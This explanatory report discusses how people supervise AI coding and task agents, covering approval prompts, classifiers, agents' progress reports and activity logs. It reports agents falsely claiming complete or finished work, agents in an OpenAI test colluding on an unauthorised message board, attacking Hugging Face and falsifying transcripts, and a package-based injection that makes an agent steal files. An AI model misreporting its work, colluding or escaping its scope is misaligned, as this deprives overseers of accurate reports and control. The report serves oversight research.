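### How often people approve, interrupt or let agents run

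Most figures on everyday use come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and records how people use it. As the newsletter Latent Space points out, nobody else has these records, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

Anthropic published its main study early in 2026. *Measuring agent autonomy*, an unofficial summary, reports that new users had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A *turn* is the work an agent does in response to one message, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

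As people gain experience, they may move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). That would be a sensible way to supervise, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean more oversight.

With manual approval, a person can stop an action by rejecting the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Suppose each turn produces ten prompts and the person has a 3 per cent chance of rejecting each one. They would reject something in about 26 per cent of turns. If the same person switched to automatic approval and interrupted 9 per cent of turns, they would stop the agent much less often, even though they interrupted more.

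Preferences may also explain part of the change. Anthropic's study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Some people may have taken a while to find the setting they already wanted. Others who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may have stopped using it before they counted as experienced.

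According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. And 62 per cent of users have bypassed prompts or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

People evidently give plans more thought than prompts, perhaps because plans are rarer and describe the work in ordinary language. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their mind or left something out of the request, so the 39 per cent doesn't show that they catch faulty plans. He and colleagues' results suggest that they often don't.

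Amplifying's *Coding Agents* offers a little evidence from outside Anthropic on whether people check finished work. It examined 230 *pull requests*, proposals to merge changes into a project's shared code, that agents had produced and projects had accepted in May and June 2026. On GitHub, the site that hosted the code, 44.3 per cent of them had no human reviewer. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3 per cent for Claude Code to 87.5 per cent for Cursor, another coding agent.

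These differences may come from the projects rather than the agents. The sample is also small, with six or more agents and an average of fewer than 40 pull requests for each. A developer may have read the code before proposing it, which GitHub wouldn't record as a review, so the figures show that a formal second check is often missing but not how often nobody read the code.

### Whether people read approval prompts

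Like the harbour's "ask first" rule, approval prompts prevent a busy or absent supervisor from letting a dangerous action through by doing nothing. Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study wanted this protection for payments, emails and subscriptions, but six of the 12 thought it unnecessary when the agent was only adding something to a shopping basket.

Most commands are probably safe, so a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that people approve prompts by habit. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

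The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The classifier allowed only six of the commands that the testers rejected, so using both checks would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone. Neither check would have stopped the other 110.

People also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

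The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a supervisor whose harbour depends on the result. Anthropic's article also doesn't report how many safe commands were blocked in the experiment, so we have only one of the two rates needed to judge the classifier.

Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't clearly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

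These results helped persuade Anthropic to change Claude Code's default. In March 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve every file write and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, auto mode became the default for most subscribers, and by late 2026 it was the usual starting mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

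Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agrees that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent tests. He also describes an attack in which a malicious package contains instructions for the agent to fetch some files before running its tests. The command looks ordinary, so neither a person nor a classifier could easily tell that it steals data. Willison would rather limit what an agent can reach, as a sandbox does.

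A supervisor can keep a few approval prompts without going back to approving every action. Magentic-UI sorts actions by whether the user can undo them. Scrolling a page needs no approval, uploading a file always does, and a language model decides less clear cases such as clicking a button. In the harbour, the coding agent could edit and test the new column freely, with installation on the live system set to "ask first".

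The wording of that one prompt would matter too. A supervisor can learn little from a raw command, but "This will replace the live queue and delete 12 open tasks" gives them a reason to stop. Verhagen's experiment also suggests that stating the consequences would help, since people took decisions back from the agent more often when they saw what could happen. The harbour should still test the prompt with planted errors, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts.

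## Can a supervisor rely on the displayed list being true and complete?

The harbour kept one approval prompt for its coding agent, just before the agent installs the new column on the live queue. The supervisor will probably look at the agent's to-do list before answering, and that list can mislead in four ways:

- *It is out of date.* The agent has finished backing up the live queue, but the item still reads "in progress".
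- *It omits work.* To fit the column in, the agent also changed how the display sorts tasks, and no item mentions this.
- *It marks unfinished work as done.* "Test the column" has a tick, but the agent checked only that the display opens.
- *The agent acts outside it.* The harbour asked for a column, and the agent has also started deleting old entries from the radio log.

Every row in the list can be accurate while the agent is working on something the list omits. A supervisor who checks each item could therefore find no errors and still miss the deletions.

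### How accurate agents' own reports are

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) measured how often agents report the right stage of a task. Agents helping simulated telecom customers had to end each message with one of four tags: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or complete. The researchers determined the true stage by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the test environment. They accepted either of the first two tags if the agent had not yet changed anything, because the environment looks the same at both stages.

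| OpenAI model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct when complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The figures for Sol and Astra ignore a formatting fault that made the strict scoring program reject many or all of their tags.

Most of the wrong mid-task tags showed a stage the agent had already left. That is worse than a slow progress bar, because "ready to act" suggests the supervisor can still prevent the change. If the coding agent's list showed "ready to install" when the installation was half done, the supervisor might think that refusing permission would leave the live queue untouched. Astra's errors are safer. It tended to report finished tasks as unfinished, which in the harbour might send a second boat to a job that was already done.

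Four of the eleven models that did the full test rarely reported, including the tag at no more than about 10 per cent of the points where it was due. In a separate test with scripted tasks, a reminder improved correct reporting by at most 9.3 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent needed for the remaining step and told it that another system would do that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent. The agents may have meant "my part is complete", which is reasonable from one agent but misleading on a shared list. A queue could avoid this ambiguity with a separate "handed over" status that changes to "done" only when the next owner finishes.

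These tags were an extra duty that the researchers added, so agents may do better or worse with the to-do lists they normally keep.

### Claims that the work is complete

For finished work, the best measurements come from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. The files all fitted within each model's limits, and the researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. They checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened, leniently counting a file if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

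| Result | Runs (of 1,140) |
|---|---|
| Saw something from every file | 366 |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 152 |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 |

Agents in this test falsely claimed to have reviewed everything 409 times, and the claim could have been true in only 366 runs, so it was wrong more than half the time. Agents that made the false claim missed defects the researchers had planted at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

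The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 left files unopened in 61 of its 100 runs. It falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of those runs and mentioned the gap in the other 25. Grok 4.6 left files unopened in 82 runs. It falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of them, but didn't mention the gap in another 54. A check that looked only for false statements would make Grok seem much more reliable than it was.

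Another language model sorted the claims into these categories, so some of the counts may be wrong. Reading every file is also not always the best way to do a review, but an agent that samples the files can report that it sampled them.

Rates can be higher still on difficult tasks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that worked from the text of web pages ended nearly every run by declaring the task complete, and 54 to 85 per cent of those runs had failed. Ordinary websites should produce fewer failures, since the test sites were altered to cause them.

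The figure from everyday use is lower but still concerning. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions with coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37 per cent. Many of those claims were partly right. For example, one agent reported that the number of pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14, when it had added four files, bringing the total to 10. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs, so the rate inside companies could differ.

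Users notice some of these errors. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, an agent misdescribed its own actions in 679 cases (10.3 per cent). One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Such counts exclude false reports that nobody noticed.

### Comparing the list with the activity log

The supervisor can check the agent's to-do list against the activity log. The agent doesn't write this log, and it records each command with its time and result.

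For the harbour's coding agent, the comparison might look like this:

| Item on the list | Agent's status | Entry in the log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the live queue | In progress | Backup finished at 13:30 | The list is out of date |
| Read the display's code | Done | Opened 9 of 11 files | The item is unfinished |
| Test the column | Done | Test passed at 13:50, column changed at 14:05 | The test covers an older version |
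| None | None | Changed the sorting code at 13:55 | The list omits work |
| None | None | Deleted 40 radio log entries at 14:10 | The agent is outside its job |

The list and the log have to be compared in both directions. Looking for evidence of each listed item reveals false ticks and old statuses, but the problems in the last two rows can be found only by looking for a listed item to match each log entry.

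Matching log entries to listed items takes care, because a genuine entry can support the wrong claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version. Another agent passed 225 tests, sent its work to the wrong place and reported "Done". In both cases, a supervisor glancing at the log would have found a success message. The supervisor also has to check which version the entry refers to and whether the work reached the place where somebody needed it.

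The log can be wrong about the outcome because it records other systems' responses. In one of the altered browser tasks, an agent requested a return from an online shop, received a success message forged by the researchers, and declared the task finished without checking the order. A log of that run would show a request followed by a success. To find the error, someone has to look at the order itself, just as the harbour supervisor would have to look at the live queue to see whether the column is there.

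Few supervisors have time to do this for every task, so software will probably do most of it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It found 87 per cent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 per cent of its alarms were right. When they just asked the same model, GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims in the report, it found 60 per cent of them, and 79 per cent of its alarms were right. The researchers judged the detector against their own answers and guided it with their own categories, so the results may overstate its accuracy. Even at 87 per cent, it would miss about one false claim in eight, so the harbour should still check the live queue directly before and after an installation.

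Catching the error early also saves work. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a false claim after a user challenged it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

### Tracing a decision to its source

The log might record that South left for the damaged hull at 02:10, but not whose decision that was or what information it was based on. A *provenance record* adds this by linking data or products, such as a mission plan, to the activities that produced or changed them and to the people or software responsible.

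Developers built a provenance service for IMPACT, the military station with the Task Manager. IMPACT's components communicate through a central message hub. The service monitored the hub and converted the relevant messages into a standard provenance format, so the developers didn't have to rewrite each component.

In one example, software that checks flight rules detects that an uncrewed aircraft is heading for a no-fly zone. A monitoring program requests a new route, and the Task Manager makes the change at once if the working agreement allows it. The record links the new route to the warning, the program that acted on it and the operator the program acted for, so an operator can trace why the aircraft turned.

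The links can also be followed forwards. If a report of hostile forces turns out to be false, the record shows which missions depended on it, and the software can prompt the operator to free the vehicles assigned to them. In the harbour, once the supervisor corrects North's old fuel figure, the display could mark every allocation that had used it.

A service that builds its record by listening to messages will repeat any false message a component sends and miss anything an agent does without sending a message. The IMPACT work was also a small demonstration and did not test whether supervisors made better decisions with such records.

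*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the idea to AI agents by adding their prompts and responses to the record. The record is meant to show, for example, which input led an agent to a decision and through which agents a piece of wrong data spread. This would help with subagents, since an agent may otherwise repeat a subagent's false claim to the supervisor as if it had checked the claim itself.

### When agents work outside the list

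In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of these went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work.

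The agents divided the work among themselves. One of them sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed parts on. Of 30 agents METR chose at random, 9 had received work that originated with that coordinator. The agents also had shared terms for who owned a job and when others should hold or stop. They had, in effect, made their own task queue and working agreement, although they sometimes ignored each other's requests.

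A task display for supervisors would have listed each agent under its original task, and every entry would have looked normal. It could not have shown the work that agents gave one another, because nobody would have entered it. To find that work, supervisors would have needed records of the agents' messages and network activity. The investigation that uncovered the agents' activity began with this kind of evidence, a security alert on 19 July about unusual use of credentials, but the attack on Hugging Face was already over.

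The display might still have helped to show where to look. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. A queue that flagged tasks as "never solved, still running" would have pointed to many of the agents involved. This is easy to see in hindsight, though, and long runs on hard tasks are normal in such tests. OpenAI also names the lack of a safe way to give up as one cause, which suggests that any task list could easily add a "can't be done" status that agents can choose without penalty.

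The incident also shows why an agent must not be able to alter its own log. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The falsifications it found were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out larger changes it had missed. For the harbour, this means storing the log on a system that the coding agent can't write to.

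Good records help only if they reach the right person. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The volume of records adds to the problem. METR's investigators spent an estimated $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days on site, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

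In a second case involving OpenAI, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Even if the harbour displayed its working agreement perfectly, it could not know whether such a model would keep to it. The harbour would also need a sandbox and a log of any attempt to escape it.

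### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logging and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as *high-risk*. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system in use.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. The article also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

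These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed both dates from those in the original Act.

Two of the listed uses are close to task allocation. One is software that dispatches emergency services or prioritises emergency calls, which may well include harbour software that sends boats to swimmers. The other is software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. This rule might apply to an employer whose queue assigned work according to each person's record, as IMPACT's designers once proposed. IMPACT itself would be exempt, because the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it writes software.

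Neither article prescribes a task queue or requires anyone to compare an agent's list with its log. A provider could satisfy Article 12 with a log that no supervisor opens during a shift. Article 14 requires more, since a supervisor who can't see that nobody has taken an emergency call would struggle to notice that the system had failed. But the provider can still choose the display.
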